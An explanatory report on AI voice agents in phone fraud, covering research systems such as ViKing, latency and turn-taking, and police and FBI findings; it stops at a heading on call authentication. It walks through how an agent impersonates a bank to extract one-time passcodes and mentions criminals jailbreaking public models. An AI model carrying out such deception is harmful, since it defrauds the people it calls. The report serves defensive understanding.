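# AI voice agents in automated phone fraud

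## How does an AI voice agent hold a scam call?

Vishing, short for voice phishing, is fraud in which a caller deceives someone into giving up information, access or money. The caller usually poses as somebody the victim has a reason to obey or help, such as a bank's security team, a tax office, a company's IT desk or a relative in trouble. Until recently, a human criminal had to hold every such conversation, but now an AI voice agent can do it. An AI voice agent is software that holds a spoken conversation by itself, using a language model (the type of program behind ChatGPT) to choose what to say.

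Phone fraud grew large even when people made the calls. Fang, Bowman and Kang (2024), in *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams*, cite an official estimate that phone scams target up to 17.6 million Americans and cost society up to $40 billion a year. But a person can hold only one call at a time. Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024), in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, note that vishing calls succeed more often than fraudulent emails, but a program can send the same email to thousands of people at once.

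The shortage of human time also affected whom criminals targeted. Croucher (2026), in *The robotic voice was a safety feature. Now it's gone*, recalls a 2012 argument by Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research about the absurd "Nigerian prince" emails. Every reply takes up the scammer's time, so an outlandish story helps by putting off everyone except the most gullible. Scammers have less reason to be selective when software can talk all day. Croucher's conclusion that everyone is now a target probably goes a little far, since calls still cost something and someone still has to collect the money.

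### Recordings, cloned voices and agents

News coverage tends to use "AI scam call" for several different things:

- A scripted call bot is an automated caller that plays fixed messages and records keypad or spoken answers, with no language model. The simplest kind only plays a message, like the robocalls in an imitation of Joe Biden's voice that reached New Hampshire voters two days before the 2024 primary.
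- Voice cloning makes synthetic speech that sounds like a particular person from a sample of that person's voice. A human criminal can use it, as an impostor did in 2025 when leaving voicemails in an imitation of Marco Rubio's voice for senior politicians.
- An AI voice agent conducts the conversation. ViKing, the research system that Figueiredo and colleagues built, phoned volunteers and talked with them while no human spoke on its side.

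The Biden recording used a cloned voice, and an AI voice agent can speak in a cloned voice or a stock one. Unlike a recording, which keeps playing whatever the person called says, an agent can respond to something unexpected. When one volunteer asked ViKing whether it knew the name of the chief executive it was asking to reach, the software made up the name "Jonathan Smith" and a history of meetings with him. Improvising does not always help the caller, and in this case the volunteer ended the call.

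### One turn of the conversation

Figueiredo and colleagues built ViKing from commercial services and about 1,000 lines of their own code. Before each call, it needs a phone number, the name of the person it is calling, a character to play, and something to find out. The call then runs in a loop.

Suppose the person who answers the call asks, "Which department are you from?" The telephone service streams the audio to ViKing. A speech-to-text program transcribes it and detects the silence that marks the end of the question. ViKing then stops listening and adds the question to a transcript of the call. The language model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4, receives the transcript and a description of the character it plays, and writes an answer. A text-to-speech program turns the answer into a synthetic voice, which the telephone service plays over the phone. ViKing starts listening again once the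 voice has finished.

Engineers call this arrangement a pipeline or cascade. The language model receives only text, so it can't detect a sceptical tone or a nervous laugh. ViKing also doesn't process incoming speech while it is speaking, so if the victim interrupts to ask "hang on, who is this?", the question is lost.

### Why delay matters

People leave almost no gap between turns. Levinson and Torreira (2015), in *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language*, put the usual gap at about 200 milliseconds, although producing speech takes over 600. Listeners must therefore start preparing an answer before the other person has finished. A more recent study of 24 languages, cited in *Human turn-taking development*, found an average gap of 59 milliseconds.

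A pipeline like ViKing's cannot start early in this way because its language model needs a finished sentence, and each later stage adds more delay. The line was silent during these waits, which averaged 2.1 seconds or less in three quarters of ViKing's calls. Several volunteers asked for quicker replies, and one suggested that the agent say "mhmm" occasionally while the volunteer was talking.

The wait would have been much longer without streaming, which means passing on each piece of work before the whole is finished. A language model produces its answer in fragments. ViKing sent each word to the text-to-speech program as soon as it was complete, and began playing sound while the model was still writing. Streaming helps most with long answers, and in about half the calls ViKing's answers took more than 15 seconds on average to play.

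Before replying, the agent must work out that the other person has stopped speaking, and streaming does not help with this step. Uberti and Malkani (2026), engineers at OpenAI, explain from their own work in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* that guessing too soon cuts people off, while guessing too late makes the system feel sluggish.

ViKing favored quick replies and treated slightly long pauses as the end of a turn. This works badly for passwords and social security numbers, which people spell out a few characters at a time with irregular pauses. ViKing took the first fragment for the complete answer, talked over the rest, and then needed the information again. This happened in 45 of 720 calls. Only 15 of those 45 were attempts to get sensitive information, but all 15 involved a password or a social security number. In the password calls, the problem was associated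 with failure more often than chance would explain, though the numbers are small.

Mishearing also causes failures. Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues (2026) point out in *EVA-Bench*, a test of voice agents for business use, that a confirmation code with one wrong character is useless, even though it scores almost perfectly on the usual measure of transcription accuracy. In many of the scams that Fang and colleagues simulated, most failures came from errors in transcribing what the victim said.

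### Models that listen while they speak

Speech-to-speech models take in sound and produce sound without separate transcription and voice stages, which preserves tone and saves time. Uberti and Malkani explain that early versions still needed a detector to signal when to start speaking. Full-duplex models do not need one because they process incoming sound while speaking. According to NVIDIA, the Moshi model introduced this ability, and NVIDIA's own PersonaPlex adds a choice of voices and roles.

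OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* describes a full-duplex model that can say "mhmm" while the user talks, or stay quiet while the user thinks. In phone fraud, staying quiet may matter more, because people on a call go off to look for a card or a letter. One of ViKing's volunteers complained that it treated every lull as its turn to speak. According to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026), outside developers have been able to build on GPT-Live since September 2026, with support for telephone calls, and the voice layer costs $0.05 a minute.

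In October 2026 Block, the company behind the payment services Square and Cash App, announced a full-duplex model trained only on recorded human conversation, with no text. The announcement, *Dessa*, includes recordings in which the model laughs mid-sentence and supplies a film title that a speaker has forgotten. These are selected clips of free conversation in which, Block says, "Nobody steers it", whereas a scam caller must keep to a false identity and a purpose. The model runs on a high-end laptop, and Block says that it runs faster than real time but gives no figure for response delay. *AI Voices Now Talk Like People. How to Beat the Scam Calls* (Stone, 2026) reported a few days after the announcement that the public could not yet use the model.

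*Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta et al., 2026) provides outside measurements of GPT-Live, comparing it with two pipelines built with the toolkits Pipecat and LiveKit. A program played a truck operator haggling over a freight rate, using the same recorded lines for every system, and timed the replies at the listener's end. The results cover 77 calls per system.

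| | Pipecat (pipeline) | LiveKit (pipeline) | GPT-Live (full-duplex) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median wait for the answer | 2.6 s | 3.1 s | 2.4 s |
| Median wait for any sound | 2.6 s | 3.1 s | 2.1 s |
| Error rate on all words | 6.0% | 4.9% | 1.5% |
| Error rate on sums of money | 13.0% | 12.6% | 2.9% |

Popoca Moran and colleagues found that GPT-Live began its answer about 0.8 seconds after the end of a spoken line, by the model's own timestamps, which matches OpenAI's published figure. Most of the remaining wait, about 1.4 seconds, was the time the sound took to travel through OpenAI's service and back. With minimal instructions and nothing to look up, the first sound arrived after 1.2 to 1.3 seconds. The test didn't include the telephone network, which would add more delay.

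Voice agents still pause many times longer than people do before replying. ViKing's 2.1 seconds in 2024 was measured differently, but the newer figures are in the same range. The larger improvement is in listening. Both pipelines stopped at almost every "uh-huh" and sometimes took it for an answer. An "ok" spoken over the agent led straight to a registered deal in 3 of 15 Pipecat calls, 2 of 15 LiveKit calls and none of the GPT-Live calls, though these counts are too small to give a reliable rate. Still, a caller who is after a six-digit code would gain more from hearing the digits correctly than from replying half a second sooner.

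### A false bank call from start to finish

A one-time passcode is a short code, valid for a few minutes, that a bank sends to a customer's phone to confirm a login or payment. Banks use these codes because passwords leak, and with a passcode required, a stolen password alone isn't enough to log in.

A criminal who wants that code typically starts with a name, a phone number and the customer's login details, perhaps from a data leak or a fake login page. The agent that Fang and colleagues tested instead asked for the username and password during the call. It introduced itself as John from Bank of America and said the bank had noticed unusual activity on the account. In a real case, the phone might display the bank's own number, because callers can falsify the number shown (caller ID spoofing).

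The victim in the test first answered with a puzzled "What?" The agent said it understood the concern and repeated its request and the reason for it, and the victim complied. A scripted call bot could only have played its next recording.

With the victim still on the line, the agent entered the username and password on the bank's real website. When the bank's system receives a correct password, it sends a passcode to the customer's registered device, just as it would if the customer were logging in. The message is genuine, and it arrives while a voice claiming to be from the bank is talking about verification, so the victim can easily take it as proof that the call is real.

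When the victim reads the one-time code aloud, the agent enters it on the bank's login page and gains access to the account. The bank cannot tell from the code who entered it, because a correct code shows only that whoever is logging in has the digits that appeared on the customer's device. The code's short lifetime offers little protection, since the agent is on the line when it arrives and uses it within seconds.

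In the test, the agent went on to the transfer page, filled in a recipient and an amount, and sent the money, retrying several steps that failed. The call lasted 183 seconds, and the researchers checked that the money had moved. A researcher played a victim willing to believe the story, and the bank transfer worked in one attempt out of five. The test shows that software can carry out every step, but it did not measure how many real customers would go along.

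Some pretexts don't require the caller to get into the victim's account. A caller posing as a tax official, for example, can use fear of a debt or penalty to make the victim pay. In the version Fang and colleagues tested, the agent posed as the US tax authority and took a gift card as payment.

A caller posing as a relative needs voice cloning to imitate a particular person, but one posing as a bank clerk can use any plausible voice because the customer doesn't know what the clerk sounds like. ViKing used stock voices throughout. *One model talks, another one thinks* reports that GPT-Live launched in ChatGPT with only predefined voices and with safeguards against mimicking real people. Developers who build on the model can get a custom voice only by applying to OpenAI and meeting its eligibility conditions. These limits make it harder to impersonate a relative, but they don't stop a caller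 from posing as a bank clerk with a stock voice. Stone cites an FBI count of more than $5 million in reported losses in 2025 from calls in which a cloned voice plays a family member in distress. The use of a cloned voice doesn't show whether a person or a program chose the words.

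## How often do people give information to an automated caller?

In *Sounds Vishy*, the peer-reviewed version of their 2024 paper, Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) had ViKing phone 240 volunteers, and 124 (52%) gave it sensitive information. Nobody had told the volunteers to cooperate, whereas the victim in Fang and colleagues' simulated bank call was willing to believe the story. The information was fictitious and the volunteers were playing a role, so the 52% figure can't be used to predict how often people would give information on real calls.

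### The ViKing experiment

The volunteers came from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Each played a secretary at an invented company and could look up its details during the calls. Some details were public, such as the address and opening hours. The sensitive ones included the chief executive's direct phone number and the secretary's password and social security number.

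ViKing called each volunteer three times. Two of the calls were harmless, such as one from a courier with a package to deliver. In the malicious call, which could come at any point in the sequence, ViKing did one of three things:

- posed as the head of a partner company and asked for the chief executive's number
- posed as IT support and asked for the password, supposedly for a compulsory security update
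- posed as the personnel department and asked for the social security number, supposedly for an audit of staff records.

The volunteers did not know that the callers were software or that any of the calls were malicious. After one man spelled out his password, ViKing thanked him and advised him not to share it with anyone without verified company identification.

The researchers recruited four groups of 60 and gave each group a stronger warning than the last. The table shows how the malicious calls ended. "Put off" means the volunteer neither agreed nor refused, and "other" covers false answers and software faults.

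| Instructions to the volunteers | Disclosed | Put off | Refused | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act professionally | 46 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Also: don't give sensitive information to unknown callers | 35 | 16 | 5 | 4 |
| Also: examples of sensitive information | 23 | 11 | 25 | 1 |
| Also: phone scammers have already targeted the company | 20 | 15 | 25 | 0 |

Outright refusals rose from 5 to 25 when the instructions gave examples. Much of the change came from the chief executive's phone number. Without a warning, 18 of 20 volunteers gave it out, and with general advice about sensitive information, 17 did. When the instructions listed direct phone numbers among the things to protect, only 8 did. For passwords, the general advice alone reduced the number of volunteers who gave them out from 14 of 20 to 8. Presumably people already think of a password as secret, whereas giving out phone numbers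 is part of a secretary's job.

News of earlier attacks made little further difference, and the drop from 23 to 20 could easily be chance. The overall decline is far too large to be chance. However, Figueiredo and colleagues ran the four groups one after another and did not assign people to them at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

Of the 116 volunteers who disclosed nothing, 48 said they weren't authorised to help, offered to transfer the call to a colleague, or asked for an email to the company's general address. ViKing then hung up, and the researchers counted the call as a failure. A more persistent caller could have accepted the transfer and asked the colleague instead.

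### Trust and suspicion

Before learning that the callers were software, 46% of the volunteers rated them mostly or highly credible, and 32% gave a rating below neutral. The paper's figure of 68% includes those who chose neutral. Volunteers who had disclosed information gave higher ratings, but they rated the callers after the calls, and people who have just given a caller their password have a reason to think well of that caller.

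The researchers then revealed that the callers were software. Even so, 63% of the volunteers said the calls compared well with ordinary phone conversations or were about the same. 82% said they had suspected AI immediately or after a few exchanges, and only nine people said they never had. If those answers are accurate, at least 81 of the 124 people who disclosed something had suspected early on that they were talking to a machine. Hindsight probably inflates this number, since the volunteers already knew the callers were software when they were asked. But people who suspect AI don't necessarily suspect fraud, especially now that legitimate companies use automated callers too.

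### Limits of the role-play

Role-play could make volunteers more or less likely to give information than they would be on a real call. They lose nothing by revealing an invented password, and because they are paid, they may feel they are supposed to be helpful. But all of them had agreed in advance to take part in studies that involve deception, which may have made them more wary than usual.

The participants had also all signed up to receive calls. The researchers rejected 20 people who let a call go to an answering machine, but a real criminal would count those calls as failures. Most of the 1,099 people who opened the study left without finishing it, for unknown reasons.

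Figueiredo and colleagues found no statistically significant link between disclosure and age, gender, education or profession, and concluded that vulnerability is universal. The sample is too narrow to support that conclusion, because the volunteers were 37 on average and only two were over 65.

The main experiment had no human callers for comparison, but an appendix describes a small test with one. A professional ethical hacker made the same kind of call to 20 people who had received the strongest warning and asked for the social security number. Ten gave it, compared with eight of the 20 people ViKing had called under the same conditions. The difference is not statistically significant, but with groups of this size the hacker would have needed 15 successes to reach significance. The test therefore rules out only a very large human advantage.

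### Tests with newer voices

ViKing's calls used 2023 and 2024 technology. *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Verdun and colleagues, 2026) tested later voices on a much larger sample of 4,100 US adults. Each person heard one recording or read one transcript, then said whether they would do what the caller asked. The voices came from human speakers and six AI systems, including systems from OpenAI, Google, Sesame and ElevenLabs.

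Overall, 16.5% of listeners said yes or were unsure. The researchers' summary, *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, gives the rates by story. Calls about a MasterCard or Gmail account had the lowest rates. A cloned voice playing the listener's sister in distress had the highest, at 36.1%, and a human voice asking for a donation reached 32.6%. The study tested 37 versions with about 110 people each, so the figures for single versions are rough.

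These percentages are lower than ViKing's, but they measure what participants predicted they would do after listening to somebody else's call. ViKing's volunteers had to respond to a caller who was waiting for an answer. People may underestimate how likely they are to comply under pressure, which would make these percentages too low, but counting "unsure" as compliance raises them.

Heiding and colleagues found that the caller's persuasiveness predicted whether people said they would comply better than how human the voice sounded. This fits ViKing's results, in which many people cooperated with a caller they took for a machine. However, Heiding's finding is weakened by having the same people rate the caller's persuasiveness and predict their own compliance, since anyone inclined to comply would naturally rate the caller as persuasive.

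### Can listeners recognise an AI voice?

Participants in the same survey identified AI voices correctly about 70% of the time, but recognised human voices as human only 24% to 46% of the time, depending on the recording. Most listeners were suspicious of both kinds of voice, so the 70% figure overstates how well they could tell them apart. People who often used AI did no better than people who never used it.

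In a smaller study, *Can You Tell It's AI?* (February 2026), Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues played 22 people 16 short clips of the openings of scam calls about a bank account, a tax problem, a lottery and a television prize. Human speakers recorded eight of the clips, and a commercial text-to-speech service produced the other eight from the same scripts. Listeners could label each clip "AI", "human" or "uncertain".

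Listeners correctly identified clips as AI or human 37.5% of the time. Bhatti and colleagues describe this as worse than guessing, but they counted every "uncertain" as a wrong answer, so 50% is not a fair benchmark. Their other measure, which compares how often listeners said "AI" to AI clips and to human clips, showed practically no ability to tell the two apart. For six of the eight AI clips the most common answer was "human", and for five of the eight human clips it was "AI".

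The listeners' reasons partly explain this. Many treated an "um", a pause or an audible breath as proof that the speaker was human, but the researchers had written the same hesitations into the scripts for both the human and the artificial voices. Listeners judged flat or very clean delivery to be artificial, even when the speaker was human. The nine or so participants with security training also got most clips wrong.

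By contrast, 82% of ViKing's volunteers said they had recognised AI early, but they were on live calls, which offer more clues than a clip of 10 to 15 seconds. About a fifth named slow replies as the main clue, and some noticed that the caller talked over them, neither of which can happen in a recording. Full-duplex models interrupt less, so interruptions are probably becoming a less useful clue, although long pauses remain. ViKing also included no human callers, and some volunteers might have judged them to be AI as well.

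### Live calls outside the laboratory

Some of the closest things to field tests have taken place at DEF CON, a yearly hacking conference. IT Brew's *DEF CON's vishing competition shows off social engineering tricks* (2024) reports that an AI calling system competed there in 2024 against two experienced human callers. One of the system's builders wrote in KnowBe4's *[PROVED] Unsuspecting Call Recipients Are Super Vulnerable to AI Vishing* that none of the people it called showed any hesitation. This is an impression rather than a measurement, and KnowBe4 sells security training.

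DirectDefense's *Hacking the Human Voice* is the winning team's account of a later DEF CON contest in which AI agents placed live vishing calls. Competitions like these show that the software works on a real phone line. But measuring how often people give information requires counting everyone called, including those who hung up or never answered.

In *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams* (2019), Tu, Doupé and colleagues ran ten phone-phishing experiments on 3,000 people at a university, none of whom knew about the study beforehand. The experiments predate voice agents built on language models. Repeating them with a 2026 model would tell us more about how often people give information to an automated caller than another survey would.

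### From information to money

A criminal who has a password still has to use it. Fang and colleagues tested this step in 2024. Their test used a willing victim, so it did not measure persuasion. They ran each scam five times.

| Scam | Successful runs | Cost of a successful run |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing a Gmail login | 3 of 5 | $0.28 |
| Stealing an Instagram login | 2 of 5 | $0.19 |
| Transferring cryptocurrency | 2 of 5 | $0.12 |
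| Posing as a tax official to get a gift card | 1 of 5 | $0.17 |
| Transferring money from a bank account | 1 of 5 | $2.51 |

Fang and colleagues' agents succeeded in 9 of 25 runs, or 36%. With only five runs per scam, the differences between scams mean little. The bank transfer was expensive because the model had to read the code of the bank's large web pages. The costs exclude failed runs. If a failed bank transfer cost as much as a successful one, each success would cost about $12.50 with failures included. These results are two years old, and models have since become much better at operating websites.

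### What a successful call costs

ViKing's malicious calls lasted 109 seconds on average and cost $0.385 each. Among the volunteers with no warning, 46 of 60 disclosed information, so each successful call cost about $0.50 ($0.385 ÷ 0.77). With the strongest warning, 20 of 60 did, which more than doubled the cost per success to about $1.16, still a trivial amount.

Real success rates may be far lower. For illustration, each successful call would cost $38.50 at a rate of 1 in 100, and $385 at 1 in 1,000. Both figures assume every call costs as much as ViKing's did, but calls that end after ten seconds would cost less, and prices have fallen. ViKing's synthetic voice cost about 28 cents a call, or 72% of the total. At GPT-Live's price of $0.05 a minute, the voice layer for a call of the same length would cost about 9 cents. These figures leave out other expenses such as lists of phone numbers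 and the people who move the stolen money.

Heiding and colleagues estimated that a human caller on US wages would lose $27 an hour. Three of the six AI systems would also lose money, and the other three would make between $1 and $3 an hour. Building the system would take about $16,000 worth of an engineer's time, so a profitable one would have to make calls around the clock for 226 to 655 days to recover that cost.

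The payback period appears to assume one call at a time, which makes the business look unimpressive. A hundred simultaneous calls at the same profit per call would cut it to between two and seven days, if the criminal could find enough phone numbers and people who answer. The estimate also overstates AI's advantage over human callers. Figueiredo and colleagues point out that scam call centres often operate where labour is cheap, and a caller there costs much less than one on US wages.

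## What have police and investigators found in real use?

Fraud gangs increasingly use voice chat bots to sort through potential victims before a human criminal takes over, according to Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026). Europol, the European Union's police agency, published the report in April 2026 as that year's Internet Organised Crime Threat Assessment (IOCTA). It makes the claim in a single sentence and doesn't name a gang that used a bot, describe a call or estimate how many people the bots have spoken to.

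Police know far more about simpler methods than about AI voice agents. Dutch and British investigators have arrested three people over a call bot that followed a fixed script, and the FBI has traced a campaign of AI-generated voice messages back to 2023. A security company found an AI voice agent built for crime on sale to criminals and has described it in detail.

### How Europol's wording changed

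In March 2025 Europol was more concerned with cloned voices than with software that talks by itself. In its *European Union Serious and Organised Crime Threat Assessment* (2025), or EU-SOCTA, which comes out every four years and draws on thousands of investigations, Europol warned that voice cloning enables new forms of fraud, extortion and identity theft, and that criminals need no special technical skills to use it. Europol also expected cloned voices, scripts written by language models and automatic translation to make romance scams more convincing. It treated fully autonomous AI as a future possibility that "could pave the way for entirely AI-controlled criminal networks".

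Europol's IOCTA report *Steal, deal and repeat* (2025) concentrates on stolen data. It found that language models were making social engineering (tricking people into giving up information or access) more effective. Criminals use them to write messages and scripts that fit a victim's language and culture, and to automate parts of the work. Europol also cites research in which people clicked on phishing messages written by language models significantly more often than on messages probably written by humans.

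The same report contains less about AI in phone calls. Europol describes vishing as increasingly popular and attributes this to services that falsify caller ID. Callers persuade victims to install remote-access software or type their passwords into a fake website, and ransomware gangs appear to be adopting the method to get into company networks. Criminals can also use a cloned voice to pose as a company's chief executive. The passage on vishing doesn't mention AI callers that hold the conversation by themselves, so the sentence about voice chat bots in 2026 is a real change.

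The 2026 report is less consistent about agentic AI, systems that plan and carry out a series of tasks by themselves. In the fraud chapter, Europol writes that agentic AI "remains a developing driver for crime". Alongside the voice bots, it lists modest uses, such as programming help and scripts for call centre staff to read. But in the closing chapter on the future, it writes that cybercriminals "have already begun leveraging agentic AI systems" that can run an entire criminal operation with little or no human involvement.

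Both statements could be true if only a few criminals have started. But the closing chapter describes what the systems can do but not what any gang has done with them, and Europol introduces it as examples of what the future might look like, so the fraud chapter is the better guide to what investigators had seen.

Europol's main source is intelligence from major investigations it supported in 2025, and it describes this information as primarily qualitative. "Increasingly" therefore reflects what investigators and experts have noticed, not a comparison of yearly bot call counts. The same report is much more precise about equipment that police have seized. Europol writes that a criminal phone service run by seven Latvians had at least 1,200 SIM boxes (devices that hold many SIM cards) and 40,000 active cards, and that its customers used it to create more than 49 million online accounts.

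The evidence is also somewhat old. Investigations from 2025 can't show what criminals have done with the newest full-duplex models.

### Bots that screen victims

Europol doesn't define "voice chat bot", and the term could cover both scripted call bots and AI voice agents. Citing intelligence from industry, Europol adds that criminals often rely on public language models they have jailbroken, or tricked into ignoring their safety rules. This suggests that at least some of the bots can converse.

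A screening bot saves time for the staff who persuade victims. If 1,000 people answer the phone and 20 of them believe the story, for example, staff speak only to those 20 instead of all 1,000. The absurd emails in Herley's argument also screened people, but a bot can do it with a believable story. Europol says that screening makes fraud centres significantly more efficient, though it gives no figure.

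This division of work also fits the experimental results. Fang and colleagues' agent was more reliable at talking than at moving money, and a gang that hands the call to a person doesn't need the software to move the money.

Investment fraud may be especially suited to screening by bots. In the EU-SOCTA, Europol noted that investment fraud gangs now find victims through online advertisements more than through cold calls. An advertisement can lead many people to leave their phone numbers, and someone then has to find out which of them have money and are willing to hand it over. However, Europol doesn't say which kinds of fraud use the bots.

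Screening also makes AI harder to find in crime records, because someone who speaks to a bot for a minute and then to a person for an hour will probably tell the police about the person.

### INTERPOL's claims

INTERPOL (2026) made a stronger claim about autonomous systems when it announced its *Global Financial Fraud Threat Assessment* in March. It said that agentic AI can plan and execute complete fraud campaigns, "from reconnaissance to ransom demands". The mention of ransom suggests extortion more than a fake call from a bank. The announcement gives no example of an AI system carrying out such a campaign.

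INTERPOL says that fraud using AI is 4.5 times more profitable than traditional fraud. This figure covers all kinds of AI, including text and images, so it can't be applied to phone calls. AI may also not be the cause of the extra profit, since the richest and best-organised gangs may have been the first to adopt it.

The same announcement describes scam centres around the world that involve hundreds of thousands of people. Traffickers have forced many of them to take part. The use of so many workers suggests that software has not yet replaced them, and gangs that pay their workers little or nothing have less to gain from doing so.

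### What the FBI's complaint figures count

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects reports of online crime from the public. In 2025 it received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of more than $893 million, according to the *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). Those complaints accounted for about 2% of all complaints and 4% of all losses.

The $893 million covers all complaints that the FBI labels "AI Related", not just those involving AI voice agents. The FBI applies the label when a complaint refers to AI, so an email written by a chatbot, a fake video of a celebrity and a call in a cloned voice all count. By this definition, a fraudulent offer of shares in an AI company would also count, even if the fraudster used no AI.

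The table compares complaints that mention AI with all complaints for four types of crime.

| Type of crime | Complaints mentioning AI | All complaints | Losses in complaints mentioning AI | All losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | 72,984 | $632 million | $8,649 million |
| Fake technical or customer support | 574 | 47,794 | $19 million | $2,135 million |
| Confidence and romance fraud | 626 | 23,159 | $19 million | $929 million |
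| Government impersonation | 260 | 32,424 | $7 million | $798 million |

Investment fraud accounts for about 71% of the losses in complaints that mention AI. The uses of AI that the FBI describes in these schemes do not require a phone call. Criminals generate thousands of different conversations with potential victims, and they make videos and voices of famous people to promote false opportunities.

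Fake support and government impersonation are closer to the calls made by ViKing and by Fang and colleagues' agents. Only about 1% of complaints in these two categories mention AI. The true share could be higher, because the FBI's breakdown by type of crime covers only about 13,500 of the 22,364 AI-related complaints. Victims may also fail to recognise a synthetic voice, or hear one only briefly before a person takes over.

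The FBI makes a similar argument about investment fraud, taking the gap between $632 million and more than $8 billion as a sign that many victims don't realise how much AI was involved. But the gap would be the same if AI had played no part in most of those cases.

People aged 60 or over filed 14% of the FBI complaints that mention AI and reported 39% of the losses. This age group was almost absent from the ViKing experiment. The losses depend on how much money people had to lose as well as how easily criminals deceived them. The FBI did not label complaints as AI-related in 2023 or 2024, so its data can't yet show whether the problem is growing.

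The FBI received about 4,700 complaints about account takeovers in 2025, with losses of $359.7 million. In its warning about these crimes, it describes criminals who pose as a bank's support staff. The figures show how much money this pretext can bring in, but they don't separate human callers from software.

### JokerOTP, a scripted call bot

Criminals can steal a lot with a bot that can't hold a conversation. One such bot, JokerOTP, called victims, warned them that criminals were trying to get into their accounts, and asked them to enter their one-time passcode. Anouk Bonekamp, who leads a cybercrime team in the Dutch police, says in The Record's *Dutch police arrest 21-year-old for alleged involvement in JokerOTP password stealer* (2026) that victims "think they're protecting themselves by providing information".

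Police in Cleveland, in the north of England, said criminals used JokerOTP more than 28,000 times in 13 countries over two years and allegedly stole at least $10 million. That is an average of roughly $360 per use, although many uses may have brought in nothing and others far more.

The investigation took three years. Police arrested the developer in April 2025 and a co-developer in August 2025, in operations in the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. In 2026 Dutch police arrested a 21-year-old man who allegedly sold the bot through Telegram and had its licence keys with him. Dutch police have also identified several Dutch buyers and plan to pursue them.

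Police did not describe any use of a language model, and the call didn't need one. The victim only had to believe one warning and enter a short code before it expired. A model would help mainly with people who hesitate or ask questions. JokerOTP's record is therefore evidence that automated calls can work on real people, but it doesn't show how much more criminals would steal if the bot could reply to what victims say.

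The automated call may not account for all of the $10 million either. The Record cites the security company Bitdefender, which described attackers posing as customer service representatives and pressing victims for their codes. The platform also included websites that imitated the login pages of real financial institutions.

### Voice messages from false officials

In May 2025 the FBI warned that criminals were impersonating senior US officials in text messages and AI-generated voice messages. Many of the people they contacted were current or former officials. The FBI first dated the campaign to April 2025, but its December update, *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025), put the start in 2023 or earlier. Those impersonated included White House and Cabinet officials and members of Congress.

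The approach usually began with a text message. The impostor briefly discussed a subject the victim knew well and almost immediately suggested moving to an encrypted app such as Signal or WhatsApp. There the impostor might offer a meeting with the president or a seat on a company's board. Later requests included copies of a passport, a transfer of money abroad and an introduction to someone the victim knew. The impostor asked some victims for an authentication code, then used it to copy their contact lists and find more people to approach.

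In both alerts, the FBI defines vishing as the use of voice memos, so the victims heard recordings of a software-produced voice and didn't have a spoken conversation with the software. The FBI doesn't say whether a person or a program wrote the messages that followed. An example of an opening text in one alert proposes a call on Signal, but the FBI doesn't say there whether such calls took place or who spoke on them.

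An impostor who sends a voice memo doesn't have to answer questions live, and can listen to the message before sending it and remake it if it sounds wrong.

The FBI's alerts don't include the number of people who received the messages or lost money. *Malicious actors use AI to pose as senior US officials, FBI says* (Vicens, 2025) reported that the bureau did not immediately answer a question about the number of recipients. Canadian authorities issued a similar warning in June 2025. *Cyber officials warn Canadians of malicious campaign to impersonate high-profile public figures* (Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre, 2025) refers readers to the FBI's alert for more information, so it adds little independent evidence about the scale.

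### ATHR, an AI voice agent for sale

ATHR is a criminal platform for callback phishing, in which victims call a phone number given in a message. Its sellers charge $4,000 plus 10% of the profits, according to *AI Meets Voice Phishing* (April 2026), an analysis by the email security company Abnormal AI.

An attack starts with an email that appears to come from a company such as Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange. One template imitates a Google warning about a locked account. The criminal can add details such as the time and location of the last login attempt to tailor the warning to the recipient. The email contains a phone number and no suspicious link, so security filters have little to detect.

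When the victim calls, ATHR connects them to a human criminal or an AI agent. The AI agent follows a ten-section script. It confirms why the victim is calling, describes suspicious activity on the account, asks about a phone number the victim won't recognise, and begins a false recovery process. The aim is to get a six-digit verification code.

During the call, ATHR can show the victim a fake login page for one of eight companies, including Google, Microsoft and Coinbase. The criminal sees which page the victim has open and can switch them to another. The page collects the password while the voice agent asks for the code.

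Europol describes a bot that finds promising victims and a person who then completes the fraud. In callback phishing with ATHR, the AI agent can take over the later step instead. The email filters for promising victims, because only people who believe its warning are likely to call, and the agent can then handle the conversation to the end.

Abnormal published screenshots of the ATHR platform. One shows a dashboard with 243 interactions and 12 active sessions, and another shows email addresses and passwords that someone had entered. The screenshots indicate that ATHR was more than an advertisement, but they don't show how many victims there were, because an interaction could be a theft, a caller who hung up at once or a test by the seller. The dashboard figures also don't show how many calls went to the AI agent and how many to a person.

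It is also unclear how well the agent converses. The settings include a text-to-speech model called Sonic 3, but Abnormal doesn't name a language model or provide a recording of a call. An agent that sticks closely to its ten sections might handle questions little better than JokerOTP did. Abnormal also has a commercial interest in the threat, since it recommends the kind of email protection it sells.

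ATHR costs $4,000 up front, compared with $16,000 for the system in Heiding and colleagues' estimate. A buyer also gets the emails and fake login pages, and doesn't need an engineer. But the seller takes a share of the profits, so ATHR would become the more expensive option once a gang's profits passed $120,000.

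## What can stop these calls, and where does each defence fail?

Caller ID spoofing makes a fake bank call more convincing by displaying the bank's number. The calling side supplies the number, so someone who calls over the internet can often enter any number in the message that sets up the call. Older phone networks pass it on unchecked. Some spoofing is lawful, such as when a business shows its main number on calls from its other lines.

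The main US defence is STIR/SHAKEN, a system in which phone companies digitally sign calls to vouch for the number displayed. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US phone companies, explains the system and its weaknesses in *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a set of rules it proposed in May.

### How a phone company signs a call

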